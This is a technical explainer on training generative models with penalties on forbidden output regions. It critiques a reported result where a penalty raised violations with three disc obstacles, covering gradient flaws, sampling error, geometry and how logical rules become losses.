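# Why penalties on forbidden regions can fail when training a generative model: non-convex and separate regions

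## How a generative model is trained with a penalty on forbidden regions

A generative model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that produces new examples resembling those in a data set, such as images, molecules, ship hulls or robot paths. In many of these uses, some outputs are unacceptable however realistic they look. For example, a robot's path must not run through a wall. Such a rule defines one or more forbidden regions, which are sets of outputs the model must not produce. The valid set contains every output outside these regions.

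A common way to teach a generative model to avoid forbidden regions is to add a training penalty to its loss, the number that training minimizes. The penalty is zero for valid outputs and positive for forbidden ones. This often helps when there is a single forbidden region with a simple shape. It is less reliable when there are several forbidden regions or when the remaining valid set has an awkward shape. Baheri (2026), in *Logic-Guided Vector Fields for Constrained Generative Modeling*, reports a case in which a model trained with the penalty produced forbidden outputs more often than one trained without it.

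### From noise to samples

A computer can easily draw random numbers from a bell curve (Gaussian noise), so many generative models learn a map from a list of such numbers to a finished sample. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a search for the network parameters θ that bring the distribution of the model's outputs as close as possible to the distribution the data came from. Nobody can write down that second distribution, so training has to rely on a finite set of examples from it.

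In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network, the generator, turns a noise vector z into a sample G(z) in a single pass. Another, the discriminator, takes a real or generated sample and outputs the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two kinds apart and the generator to raise the discriminator's output on G(z). The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter who must learn to make money that is indistinguishable from genuine money. Lai and colleagues call this training procedure notoriously unstable.

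Diffusion models generate each sample in many small steps. In training, a fixed procedure gradually adds noise to the data until the data is almost entirely lost, and a network learns to undo this at every noise level. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, so that coarse structure appears before fine detail. Each sample requires many passes through the network, but the partly denoised sample can be modified between passes.

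Flow matching keeps the gradual path and has a very plain training recipe, which Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, set out in a few lines. Draw a noise point x_0 and a data example x_1, pick a time t at random between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

x_t = (1−t)·x_0 + t·x_1

At t = 0 this is pure noise and at t = 1 it is the data example. In between, the point moves along a straight line with constant velocity x_1 − x_0. The network v receives only the point x_t and the time t, and training minimises the squared error between its output and that velocity, averaged (E) over all the random draws:

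L_data(θ) = E ‖v(x_t, t) − (x_1 − x_0)‖²

To generate a sample, one draws fresh noise and follows the network's velocity in small steps until t = 1.

Many pairs of noise and data pass through the same x_t, each with its own velocity. The mean minimizes squared error, so the best possible network outputs the average of all the velocities compatible with x_t, as *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) explains. Averaging also bends the paths that generated samples follow. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) emphasizes that these paths can be curved even though every training line is straight, and even with a perfect network.

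The velocity also yields a one-step guess at the finished sample, the predicted endpoint:

x_t + (1−t)·v(x_t, t)

This extends the current velocity over the remaining time. If v is the true difference x_1 − x_0, the noise cancels, leaving exactly x_1. A perfectly trained network predicts an averaged velocity, so the result is the average of all the finished samples that x_t could have come from. At t = 0, x_t carries no information about x_1, so the predicted endpoint is the mean of the data set, which may not resemble any example in it. *Less Noise, More Motion* (2026), a paper on generating human movement, uses the same expression and treats diffusion and flow matching as one family whose members differ mainly in their noise schedule and in how the loss weights each time. A problem with averaged endpoints in flow matching is therefore likely to occur in diffusion too.

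### Why valid training data are not enough

If every training example obeys the rule, a model that matched the data distribution exactly would never break it. Real models don't match it exactly, and *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching via Randomized Exploration* (Huan, Liu and Aeron, 2025) attributes this to the network's limited capacity and to a finite set of training examples, which may leave parts of the valid set uncovered. *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues, 2023) likens the task to training a classifier on data from only one of its two classes. The data don't show where the boundary between valid and invalid outputs lies. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (2018) argues that some theoretical limits are inherent to any model trained without a validity oracle, a procedure that can determine whether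 a given output is valid.

The loss is part of the problem. In the lecture notes *Course Overview and Taxonomy of Constraints*, Fioretto (2026) points out that the usual training objectives reward a good fit on average, so a model can fit the data very well and still assign some probability to forbidden regions.

A generative model can produce samples outside the valid set even when that set is as simple as a solid ball. In tests by Huan and colleagues, plain flow matching put about 24 of every thousand samples outside a ball in 8 dimensions, and about 91 of every thousand outside one in 20 dimensions.

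The obvious remedy is to leave the model unchanged and reject its invalid samples. If a share p of the samples is valid, each valid one takes 1/p draws on average. When 2 per cent of samples are invalid, that is about 1.02 draws, and rejection is hard to beat. But in a study of ship hulls by Regenwetter and colleagues, a model trained on 30,000 valid hulls produced valid ones only 6 per cent of the time, or about one in every 17 draws. If checking a design requires a simulation, each usable hull then takes about 17 simulations. Fioretto notes that the acceptance rate can become exponentially small where valid outputs are rare. Rejection also cannot restore kinds of valid output that the model hardly ever produces.

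### Violation functions and the combined loss

A yes-or-no test of validity is enough for rejecting samples but not for training. Its value is constant on either side of the boundary, so, as Huan and colleagues observe, its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent has no slope to follow. A violation function ℓ(x) supplies the slope. It is zero on valid outputs, positive on forbidden ones, and has a gradient almost everywhere. Baheri uses three in two dimensions:

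- **Half-plane.** For a point with coordinates (a, b), the rule is a + b ≥ 0 and the violation function is ℓ = max(0, −(a + b)). At (−1, −1) it equals 2, and the downhill direction points straight at the boundary.
- **Disc obstacle.** The forbidden region is a disc with centre c and radius r, and ℓ = max(0, r − ‖x − c‖). This is the depth inside the disc. Downhill is directly away from the centre, and at the centre itself there is no gradient, because every way out is equally short.
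- **Ring.** A valid point must lie at a distance between r_min and r_max from the origin, so ℓ = max(0, r_min − ‖x‖) + max(0, ‖x‖ − r_max). Baheri sets the limits at 1.5 and 2.8. A point at distance 1 then has violation 0.5 and gets a push outwards; a point at distance 3 has violation 0.2 and gets a push inwards.

All three are built from hinge penalties, which have the form max(0, depth inside the forbidden region). A hinge penalty is zero everywhere outside its region, so a valid sample very close to the boundary adds nothing to the loss, and the penalty does not push it farther away. For several obstacles, Baheri adds up their violation functions.

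The combined loss is the data loss plus a weight λ times the average violation:

L(θ) = L_data(θ) + λ · E[ℓ(x̂)]

Here x̂ is the point where we evaluate the violation function. By the chain rule, the penalty contributes λ times the slope of ℓ at x̂ times the rate at which x̂ changes with θ to the gradient. So a hinge penalty alters the network only when x̂ is inside a forbidden region and x̂ changes with θ.

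Methods differ in their choice of x̂. Huan and colleagues run the whole generation procedure during training and penalise the finished sample by its distance from the valid set. This penalises the model's actual output, but it increased training time from 3 to 5 minutes on their two-dimensional problems and from 10 to 20 minutes on a ten-dimensional one. *When do explicit penalties improve flow matching?* (Kunkel, González-Sanz and Langer, 2026) analyses penalties on an endpoint that the model predicts from a partly noisy training point. In one version of the analysis, the endpoint is computed with the one-step formula above, which takes little computation because it needs no simulated path.

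Baheri applies the penalty to the intermediate points x_t, with a weight that grows with t, arguing that violations near t = 0 are often unavoidable while the points are still mostly noise. However, each x_t is a mixture of a noise draw and a data example and does not depend on the network, so the penalty as printed has zero gradient with respect to θ. It could change the trained model only if the code evaluates ℓ at some other point.

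Whatever the choice of x̂, a training penalty adds only a finite amount to the loss for violations, so it does not rule them out. Huan and colleagues state that their method has no formal guarantee.

### Convex sets, holes and separate valid regions

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A half-plane and a solid disc are convex, but a ring is not, because the segment between two opposite points crosses the hole.

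A disc obstacle is convex, but the valid set around it is not, because the segment between valid points on opposite sides of the disc can pass through the forbidden region. Of Baheri's three shapes, only the half-plane leaves a convex valid set. If the valid set is closed and convex, an invalid sample has exactly one nearest valid point, and so one natural repair. Fioretto warns that there may be several in the non-convex case. From the centre of a disc obstacle, for example, every point on the rim is equally near. Convexity also ensures that the average of valid points is valid. A predicted endpoint is an average, so without convexity it can land inside an obstacle when the valid points being averaged lie on opposite sides.

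A set is connected if it is all in one piece. For the shapes here, this means a continuous curve inside the set can join any two of its points. The ring is connected but not convex.

A valid set with holes is like a lake with three islands, where the water is valid and the land is forbidden. A boat cannot always sail straight to its destination, but it can get there by going around the islands. Separate valid regions are like two lakes with a strip of land between them, so a boat cannot sail from one to the other.

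The number of forbidden regions does not determine whether the valid set is connected. Baheri's valid set is a ring, which is a single piece even though there are two separate forbidden regions, the inner disc and everything beyond the outer rim. If the ring were forbidden instead and everything else allowed, there would be one forbidden region and two separate valid pieces. Dimension also matters. On a line, any forbidden interval with valid points on both sides splits the valid set, while in the plane a barrier must run all the way across or form a closed loop to do so.

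Holes in a valid region and gaps between valid regions cause different problems. With holes, a model that maps noise continuously to data can in principle avoid every violation, but training may not find such a model. A sample inside a hole can leave in several directions, and the local slope of the penalty may point away from the data the sample should join. When there are two separate valid regions, part of the problem exists before training. A continuous map turns the connected space of noise into a connected set of outputs, so a model that reaches both regions must also place some outputs in the forbidden region between them. The share of these outputs may be tiny, but no choice of loss can make it exactly zero.

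### Violation rate and fidelity

The violation rate is the share of generated samples that fall in a forbidden region. Fidelity is how closely the distribution of generated samples matches the data. A common measure of fidelity is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average similarity within the generated samples and within the data to the average similarity between the two sets. It is near zero when the distributions match.

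Baheri proves that when all the data are valid, a model that puts any probability on the forbidden region cannot have an MMD of exactly zero, for the usual kinds of similarity function. But a model with no violations can still have terrible fidelity. Kunkel and colleagues give the extreme case, a generator whose samples are all valid but crowd around one point, while the data spread across the whole valid set. Regenwetter and colleagues found a milder effect in practice, in which models trained with validity objectives tend to collapse into part of the valid set because staying away from the boundary also means missing the data near it.

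Kunkel and colleagues describe the trade-off exactly for flat valid sets, such as a line in the plane. They measure fidelity by the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average squared distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a flat set, this is the sum of two terms: the average squared distance of the samples from the valid set, and the mismatch that remains after moving every sample to its nearest valid point. A penalty improves the model only if it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second. On curved sets, the sum also includes a term that mixes the two, so the condition is less simple.

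A paper that reports only one of the measures can therefore make a poor model look good. Huan and colleagues tested five methods on a valid set made of two separate boxes. One of them, a projected diffusion model, moves each sample to a nearby valid point at every step of generation, and it produced no violations. But its sliced Wasserstein distance from the data (lower is better) was 0.566, the worst of the five. Plain flow matching scored 0.226, and about 5 in every thousand of its samples fell outside the boxes.

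## An experiment in which the penalty raised the violation rate

Baheri's method, Logic-Guided Vector Fields, adds a training penalty to ordinary flow matching. The penalty lowered the violation rate for the half-plane and the ring. With three disc obstacles, the rate rose from 1.7 to 2.5 per cent, and fidelity got worse. Baheri attributes this to a "complex, non-convex loss landscape created by multiple disjoint forbidden regions", which can hinder gradient descent.

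The idea is reasonable, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, and the penalty in the printed algorithm cannot affect the network. The obstacles also have more in common with the ring, where the penalty seemed to help, than Baheri's explanation implies.

### How Baheri trained and tested the models

At each training step, the program evaluates the violation function at the mixed point x_t, multiplies the result by a weight λ(t), and adds the product to the usual flow-matching loss. The weight rises linearly with t up to a maximum, λ_max.

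For each two-dimensional result, Baheri drew 2,000 samples and counted how many broke the rule. The paper's headline reductions of 59 to 82 per cent come from combining the penalty with a correction applied during sampling. The figures below are for the penalty alone.

The three obstacles are discs:

- a central one with centre (0, 0.5) and radius 1.2
- a lower-left one with centre (−1.8, −0.8) and radius 0.9
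- an upper-right one with centre (1.2, 1.8) and radius 0.8

The data form three Gaussian modes centred at (−2.5, −2.0), (2.5, 2.5) and (2.0, −1.5). Baheri chose these positions so that a straight line from the origin to each mode runs into an obstacle.

| Rule | Violations without penalty | Violations with penalty | MMD (×10⁻³) without penalty | MMD (×10⁻³) with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-plane | 44 (2.20%) | 40 (2.00%) | 0.89 | 0.99 |
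| Ring | 113 (5.65%) | 69 (3.45%) | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Three obstacles | 34 (1.70%) | 50 (2.50%) | 0.40 | 0.68 |

With the obstacles, the penalised model's samples broke the rule 47 per cent more often and matched the data less closely. The penalty therefore did not produce the familiar trade-off, in which a model loses some fidelity but gains validity.

Baheri also reports the violation function averaged over all 2,000 samples, most of which contribute zero. This average rose about 12 per cent, from 0.0041 to 0.0046, much less than the violation rate. Dividing it by the violation rate gives the average depth of a violation, which is 0.24 without the penalty and 0.18 with it. The penalised model had more violations, but they were shallower. A hinge penalty adds up the depths of violations rather than counting them, so the quantity it is supposed to reduce hardly changed.

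### The printed penalty has no gradient

The printed algorithm adds E[λ(t)·ℓ(x_t)] to the data loss. This term contributes to the gradient

E[λ(t)·∇ℓ(x_t)·∂x_t/∂θ]

The last factor is the rate at which x_t moves when the parameters change:

∂x_t/∂θ = (1−t)·∂x_0/∂θ + t·∂x_1/∂θ = 0

Both terms are zero because x_0 comes from a fixed bell curve and x_1 from a fixed data set. The random time t doesn't depend on the network either, so the gradient is zero for every draw, not just on average.

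For example, suppose the rule is the half-plane a + b ≥ 0, with x_0 = (−1, −1), x_1 = (1, 2) and t = 0.25. Then x_t = (−0.5, −0.25), and the violation is 0.75. The velocity the network outputs at this point does not change x_t, so the violation remains 0.75. The penalty therefore adds an amount to the loss that the network cannot lower.

If Baheri's code matches the printed algorithm, λ_max has no direct effect on training. Two runs with the same random seed would produce the same network, apart from rounding, whether λ_max was 0 or 50, unless it had an indirect effect, for example because the program used the total loss to decide when to stop. Any other difference between the penalised and unpenalised models would come from different random draws.

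Baheri's test of the weight makes it unlikely that the code matches the paper. On the half-plane, the violation rate, averaged over three training runs, fell from 1.78 per cent at λ_max = 0 to 0.20 per cent at λ_max = 10, and to zero at 20 and above. A term with no gradient could not cause such a steady fall. The code therefore probably evaluates the violation function at a point that depends on the network, and there are two obvious candidates for that point.

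One is the predicted endpoint, x_t + (1−t)·v(x_t, t). In the example above, a network that outputs the velocity (0, 0) has its predicted endpoint at (−0.5, −0.25), with a violation of 0.75. If it outputs (0.6, 0.6), the endpoint moves to (−0.05, 0.2), which is valid, so the penalty is zero. The penalty now has a gradient that training can follow. But the derivative of the endpoint with respect to θ contains a factor 1 − t. If the weight is λ_max·t, the gradient is scaled by λ_max·t(1−t), which is largest halfway along the path and zero at the end, and this would defeat the purpose of a weight that grows with time.

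The other candidate is a point on a path that the network itself generates. The abstract describes a penalty on violations "along continuous flow trajectories", which fits this reading. Each step of such a path has the form

x_{k+1} = x_k + Δt·v(x_k, t_k)

so the dependence on θ builds up from one step to the next:

∂x_{k+1}/∂θ = (I + Δt·∂v/∂x)·∂x_k/∂θ + Δt·∂v/∂θ

Here I is the identity matrix, and ∂v/∂x measures how the velocity changes with position. The derivative with respect to θ is zero at the initial noise point. After one step it is Δt·∂v/∂θ, which is generally not zero, and later steps carry it forward and add to it. Huan and colleagues train this way but penalise only the last point of the path.

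These two penalties would train different networks, because a penalty on predicted endpoints acts on one-step guesses, while a penalty on simulated paths acts on points the model actually visits. Explaining the obstacle result by the shape of the forbidden regions therefore requires knowing which penalty produced it. The training code would show which one was used.

### How much of the gap could be chance

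Two equally good models will usually produce different numbers of violations in 2,000 samples. The standard error of the difference between two measured rates p_1 and p_2, each from n independent samples, is

√(p_1(1−p_1)/n + p_2(1−p_2)/n)

With p_1 = 0.017, p_2 = 0.025 and n = 2,000, the standard error of the gap is 0.0045, or 0.45 percentage points. The gap between the obstacle models is 0.8 points, about 1.8 standard errors. Two models with the same true violation rate would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 8 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the penalty's effect on the violation rate runs from a decrease of 0.1 points to an increase of 1.7. If both models started from the same 2,000 noise points, some of the randomness would cancel and the gap would be somewhat stronger evidence of a real difference.

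The same formula gives a gap of 0.4 standard errors for the half-plane, so the small improvement there is weak evidence of a real effect. The gap for the ring is 3.3 standard errors, which is too large to attribute to the choice of samples.

The increase in average violation is even weaker evidence. If every violating sample lay at the same depth, its standard error would be about 0.001, twice the observed increase. Any spread in the depths would make the standard error larger.

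The fidelity scores may be noisy too. Suppose that Baheri computed the squared MMD with a Gaussian similarity function, comparing 2,000 generated points with 2,000 data points. The simplest estimator counts each point's similarity to itself, which is always 1. Because of this, it gives a positive value on average even when both sets come from the same distribution. That average is

(1/2,000 + 1/2,000)·(1 − s)

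where s is the average similarity between two independent points. It can be as high as 1.0×10⁻³, depending on s. The obstacle scores of 0.40×10⁻³ and 0.68×10⁻³ are no larger than this, so the difference between them may be chance. An estimator that leaves out the self-comparisons would remove the offset, though not the random variation.

All these calculations treat the two trained networks as fixed, but training the same model again with a different random seed gives a different network. Baheri's results for the half-plane suggest that this variation could be important. Flow matching with no penalty has a violation rate of 2.20 per cent in the main results, 1.78 per cent in the test of the weight, and 0.50 per cent in a test that compares the parts of the method. The last two figures are averages over three runs. Some of the spread may come from differences in settings, but it is about twice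 the gap between the obstacle models. The penalised half-plane model varies slightly more, from 2.00 per cent in the main results to 0.20 per cent in the comparison of parts.

If the violation rate has a standard deviation of s percentage points across training runs, the standard error of the gap becomes √(0.45² + 2s²). With s = 0.5, the standard error is 0.84 points, which is larger than the obstacle gap.

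The benefit was also uneven in Baheri's tests in higher dimensions, where the coordinates had to add up to at least zero. This makes the valid set a half-space, which is convex in any number of dimensions. The penalty cut violations from 14.8 to 3.2 per cent in 100 dimensions, but only from 9.1 to 7.0 per cent in 50. The forbidden region had the same shape in both tests, so something else must explain the difference, possibly chance variation between training runs.

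The ring result gives little support to Baheri's explanation that non-convexity caused the failure, whichever penalty the code uses. If the code matches the printed algorithm, the penalty did nothing, and the ring's 2.2-point improvement must come from differences between training runs. Differences of that size could easily produce the obstacle result as well. If the code uses a penalty with a real gradient, the penalty apparently helped on the ring, even though the ring's valid set is non-convex.

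### The obstacles and the ring compared

Two of the obstacles overlap, although Baheri calls the obstacles disjoint. The centres of the central and upper-right discs are √(1.2² + 1.3²) = 1.77 apart, which is less than the sum of their radii, 2.0. A channel 0.12 wide separates the central and lower-left obstacles, because their centres are 2.22 apart and their radii add up to 2.1. The lower-left and upper-right obstacles are far apart.

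Two of the three discs overlap, so there are two separate forbidden regions: a lopsided shape made of the two merged discs, and a single disc. The overlap has an area of only 0.14, compared with about 9.1 for the three discs together, so it probably made little difference to training. But it matters for the comparison with the ring, which also has two separate forbidden regions and a non-convex valid set. In the text, Baheri nevertheless groups the ring with the half-plane as a convex geometry and contrasts both with the obstacles. That grouping makes the results look as if the penalty helps with convex rules and hurts with non-convex ones.

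However, if most of the ring model's violations were beyond the outer rim, the penalty could have removed them without reducing violations in the hole. Violations beyond the rim are easy to correct because the penalty pushes every stray point there inwards, exactly as it would if the valid set were a solid disc. Baheri does mention samples that would exceed the outer limit without the sampling-time correction. Separate counts for the hole and the outer region would show whether the penalty helped with both.

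The obstacle violations need the same kind of breakdown. Baheri found that plain flow matching put samples in all three discs, but the discs are at very different distances from the data. The centres of the lower-left and upper-right modes are only 0.49 and 0.68 from the edges of their nearest obstacles, so samples that land slightly too far from these modes can easily end up inside an obstacle. The central obstacle is more than 1.6 from the centre of every mode. Unless the modes are very wide, a sample that finishes there has probably failed to reach any of them. A penalty might fix one kind of violation and make the other worse, and the overall violation rate would not show this.

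### Noise that starts inside an obstacle

The central obstacle is also difficult because of its position. The starting noise follows a standard Gaussian centred on the origin, which lies inside this obstacle, 0.5 from its centre. Integrating the density over the disc shows that about 47 per cent of samples start inside it. Including the other two obstacles, and counting the overlap once, raises the total to about 57 per cent.

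A penalty along the whole path therefore cannot start at zero, because training can teach the network to move points out of an obstacle but cannot change where the noise places them. With a penalty on simulated paths, the lowest loss may come from moving these points out quickly at the start, even if that sends some of them in the wrong direction for the data. The rising weight reduces this pressure because it penalizes early violations only lightly.

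Yet the other two problems have the same difficulty. The half-plane boundary passes through the origin, so exactly half of the noise starts on the forbidden side. For the ring, the share of the noise with an invalid starting point is

(1 − e^(−1.5²/2)) + e^(−2.8²/2) ≈ 0.675 + 0.020 = 0.695

About 70 per cent of the ring's starting points are invalid, more than with the obstacles, and almost all of them are in the hole. If invalid starting points were enough to make the penalty raise the violation rate, it should have raised the rate more for the ring than for the obstacles.

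The details of the geometry could still matter. A point in the ring's hole can reach the valid set by moving outwards in any direction, and can then move along a continuous band of valid points. But a point that leaves the central obstacle towards the upper right enters another obstacle. This explanation is more specific than non-convexity, and one could test it by moving only the upper-right disc away.

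### Penalties that worked with several regions

Other experiments have used penalties with a real gradient on problems with several regions. Aghazadeh, Malekzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodic Trajectory Design by Learned Pushforward Maps*, come close to the comparison that Baheri's explanation needs. They plan routes for drones that should spend more time over some parts of an area than others. A network trained by flow matching maps points from a simple route to positions over the area, and the drone must keep out of circular no-fly zones. Their penalty for a zone with centre c and radius r is

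E[max(0, r − ‖G(z) − c‖)²]

where G(z) is the finished position that the network produces from the starting point z. Since G(z) depends on the network's parameters, this penalty can change the network. Squaring the depth also makes the push weaker near the edge of the zone.

Aghazadeh and colleagues trained each version on data from Milan, three times with a single no-fly disc and three times with four separate ones. The penalty reduced the share of the route inside the zone from 2.27 to 0.011 per cent with one disc, and from 1.56 to 0.189 per cent with four. The improvement with four discs is much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.18 points without the penalty and 0.08 with it. Coverage, measured by the correlation between the time spent in each place and the target, also improved slightly, from 0.839 to 0.865 with one disc and from 0.908 to 0.911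 with four.

The penalty cut violations by a factor of about 8 with four discs, compared with about 200 with a single disc. Several regions may be harder to avoid, but the two problems also differ in where the discs are, and the forbidden areas may not be equal. The choice of weight may matter too, since the researchers picked the best weight for each version from a search with only one random seed.

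The four discs did cause a serious problem when the researchers added a second penalty, on the drone's energy use. With both penalties, the route with one disc still spent only 0.011 per cent of its time in the no-fly zone, but the route with four discs spent 11.9 per cent, almost as much as the 13.2 per cent that the energy penalty gave by itself. So a penalty that works with several forbidden regions can stop working when another goal conflicts with it. With the no-fly penalty alone, violations fell greatly despite the four separate holes in the valid set.

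The penalty that Huan and colleagues apply to the finished sample also has a gradient. On their two-box problem, it reduced violations from 4.58 to 0.073 per thousand samples, and the sliced Wasserstein distance from the data improved slightly, from 0.226 to 0.217. These are averages over 100 batches of 10,000 samples, so sampling error is negligible for a drop this large. They don't show how much the result would vary if the researchers retrained the model, but that variation would have to be very large to explain a 60-fold reduction.

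Both experiments differ from Baheri's problem. The drone network starts from points spread evenly over a ring-shaped area, whereas Baheri starts from Gaussian noise. The two boxes are separate valid regions, rather than holes in a single valid region. But the experiments do show that a training penalty does not always fail when the valid set is non-convex or the forbidden set has several parts.

### Runs that would settle the question

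Baheri's experiment shows only that one penalised model produced somewhat more violations than one unpenalised model, on a problem with several awkward features. A convincing test would need little compute, because these networks generate points in the plane.

Drawing more samples is the easiest improvement. With 100,000 samples from each model, sampling error alone would give the gap a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points, down from 0.45. The main uncertainty would then be variation between training runs, which more runs would reduce. If the rate varies by 0.5 points from run to run, about seven runs of each model would be enough to detect a true gap of 0.8 points four times out of five at the 5 per cent significance level.

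The test should compare three versions of the loss: no penalty, the penalty exactly as printed, and a penalty on the finished sample. The printed version is a check on the code, because with the same seed it should give the same network as no penalty. Any clear difference would mean that the code doesn't do what the paper describes.

To isolate the effect of having several regions, the test should compare one obstacle with three obstacles of about the same total area, such as a disc of radius 1.2 and three non-overlapping discs of radius 0.69. The two arrangements should also contain similar shares of the starting noise and give similar violation rates without a penalty, because a disc in the middle of the noise is harder to avoid than one at the edge. The training data should contain no invalid points, because a model that copies invalid data will break the rule however well it learns.

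If a penalty on the finished sample consistently lowers the violation rate with one disc and raises it with three, the result will support Baheri's explanation. If the penalty raises the rate in both cases, the cause is more likely to be the hole itself or the noise that starts inside it. If it lowers the rate in both, the original increase was probably due to chance or to how the code applied the penalty.

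## How a logical rule becomes a loss, and when this creates traps

Baheri attributes the obstacle result to a loss landscape in which several forbidden regions hinder gradient descent. The simplest check is to leave out the network and run gradient descent on a single sample, with the violation function as the only loss. The sample gets stuck if it reaches a spurious minimum, a point that breaks the rule but where no small step lowers the loss.

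Spurious minima come from how one turns the rule into a formula, not from non-convexity alone. Baheri's three discs contain none.

### Translating a rule into a loss

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) shows how to turn any rule that combines comparisons with "and", "or" and "not" into a loss, using a sum for "and" and a product for "or". A common alternative uses a maximum for "and" and a minimum for "or".

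| Part of the rule | Loss in DL2 | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| t ≤ u | max(0, t − u) | the same |
| A and B | loss of A + loss of B | the larger loss |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B | the smaller loss |

DL2 has no separate operation for "not". It moves the negation inwards until it reaches a comparison and then reverses the comparison. For example, "not (A and B)" first becomes "(not A) or (not B)".

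For example, suppose a wall fills the stretch between 0 and 3 on a line, so a position x is valid if x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 3. The two comparisons become the losses max(0, x) and max(0, 3 − x). DL2 multiplies them, which gives x(3 − x) inside the wall, a smooth hump that peaks at 2.25. Taking their minimum instead gives a tent-shaped loss that peaks at 1.5 and equals the distance to the nearest edge of the wall.

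Avoiding a disc obstacle requires only one comparison, ‖x − c‖ ≥ r, which becomes Baheri's hinge penalty. Avoiding several discs requires all the comparisons to hold, a logical "and", so Baheri adds up the hinges.

Fischer and colleagues prove that the DL2 loss is zero exactly when the rule holds. The same is true of the version that uses maximum and minimum. The two losses therefore agree on which points are valid, but elsewhere they can slope in different directions, and gradient descent depends on those slopes.

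### Why distance has no traps

Let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest valid point, counting the boundary as valid. Suppose x is invalid and p is a nearest valid point. A short step of length s from x straight towards p leads to a point x′, and

d(x′) ≤ ‖x′ − p‖ = d(x) − s < d(x)

This proof makes no assumption about the shape of the valid set. The set can have holes or consist of many pieces, and every invalid point still has a direction that reduces its distance to the set. At the centre of a disc obstacle, the gradient doesn't exist, but a step in any direction reduces the distance. So non-convexity alone cannot trap a single sample that is free to move.

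When the forbidden regions do not overlap, the sum of their depths equals this distance, because a sample inside one region has zero depth in all the others and its shortest way out cannot end inside another region. This holds for Baheri's ring and for any number of separate discs. Separate regions, which Baheri blames, are therefore the harmless case, at least for a free sample. Huan and colleagues used this distance in their two-box experiment, where the penalty worked well.

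The argument does not account for the fact that all samples share one network and that the data loss acts on them alongside the penalty. Training can therefore stall even where the violation function slopes downhill.

### A trap on a line

Overlapping regions are different. Suppose the intervals (0, 3) and (2, 5) are both forbidden, so together they rule out everything between 0 and 5. The depth is min(x, 3 − x) in the first interval and min(x − 2, 5 − x) in the second. Each depth is zero outside its own interval.

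The sum of the depths rises to 1.5 at x = 1.5, then falls to 1 at x = 2. It stays at 1 between x = 2 and x = 3, because a step to the right reduces the first depth and increases the second by the same amount. It then rises again to 1.5 at x = 3.5. The gradient is zero for a sample on this plateau, even though every valid point is at least 2 away.

Halving the weight of the second term makes matters worse. Between 2 and 3 the loss is now

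(3 − x) + ½(x − 2) = 2 − x/2

which falls from 1 to 0.5. Beyond 3 only the second term is left, and it rises to 0.75. The loss therefore has a strict minimum at x = 3, where the nearest valid point is 2 away.

Other ways of writing the same rule give other traps:

| Loss | x = 1.5 | x = 2 | x = 2.5 | x = 3 | x = 3.5 | Where samples get stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of depths | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | anywhere from 2 to 3 |
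| Sum, second weight halved | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Sum of squared depths | 2.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Larger of the two depths | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| DL2 (product for "or") | 2.25 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 2 and 3 |
| Distance to the valid set | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | nowhere |

A sample that starts between 1.5 and 3.5 and takes small steps gets stuck under every loss except the distance. If starting points are spread evenly over the forbidden stretch, 40 per cent of them fall in this range.

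The trap comes from a contradictory way of obeying both parts of the rule. From a point x between 2 and 3, leaving the first interval on the right adds 3 − x to the loss, and leaving the second on the left adds x − 2. The total is 1, while leaving both on the same side adds at least 2. But no point is both above 3 and below 2, so the lowest-loss combination cannot lead to an allowed point.

Merging the intervals before translating the rule removes the problem. The merged rule, "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 5", has the same meaning, and both of its translations, x(5 − x) and min(x, 5 − x), have a single peak and no dip.

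Adding losses also means that repeating a condition changes the result. "A and A and B" means the same as "A and B", but its loss gives A double weight. Listing the first interval twice gives the landscape the same shape as halving the second weight, and the plateau turns into a strict minimum.

A maximum ignores repetition, but it responds only to the worst violation. According to Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, some compromise of this kind is unavoidable. They cite a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no operation combining two real numbers can at once ignore repetition, give the same result however the parts are grouped, and improve whenever either part improves.

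Flinkow and colleagues give up exact indifference to repetition. Their logic replaces the maximum of two losses a and b with the smooth function

(1/p)·log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

and replaces the minimum with a matching formula. As p grows, these approach the ordinary maximum and minimum. Smoothness does not remove the trap, however. With p = 5, the loss for the two intervals has a minimum of about 0.64 at x = 2.5, between barriers of about 1.36.

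### Overlapping discs

In the plane, a sample can go around a place where two pushes oppose each other. Where two discs overlap, the sum of their hinge penalties is

ℓ(x) = r_1 + r_2 − (‖x − c_1‖ + ‖x − c_2‖)

On the segment between the centres, the two distances add up to D, the distance between the centres, so ℓ is constant at r_1 + r_2 − D. The two gradients point in opposite directions there and cancel. Off the segment, the triangle inequality makes the sum of the distances larger than D, so ℓ is smaller. The segment is therefore the top of a ridge. A sample exactly on it would stay there, but any sideways displacement sends it downhill.

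For Baheri's overlapping discs, the ridge is about 0.23 high, and the gradients cancel along a stretch about 0.23 long. A sample 0.1 to the side has a penalty only about 0.01 lower, so it moves slowly at first.

The rest of the two discs contains no trap either. From any point off the segment, a sample can move away from both centres at once, which reduces every positive depth. From a point on the segment, a sideways step does the same. This holds for any positive weights, but not on the line, where there is no sideways direction. Baheri's third disc does not touch the others, so a free sample can leave all three obstacles by moving downhill.

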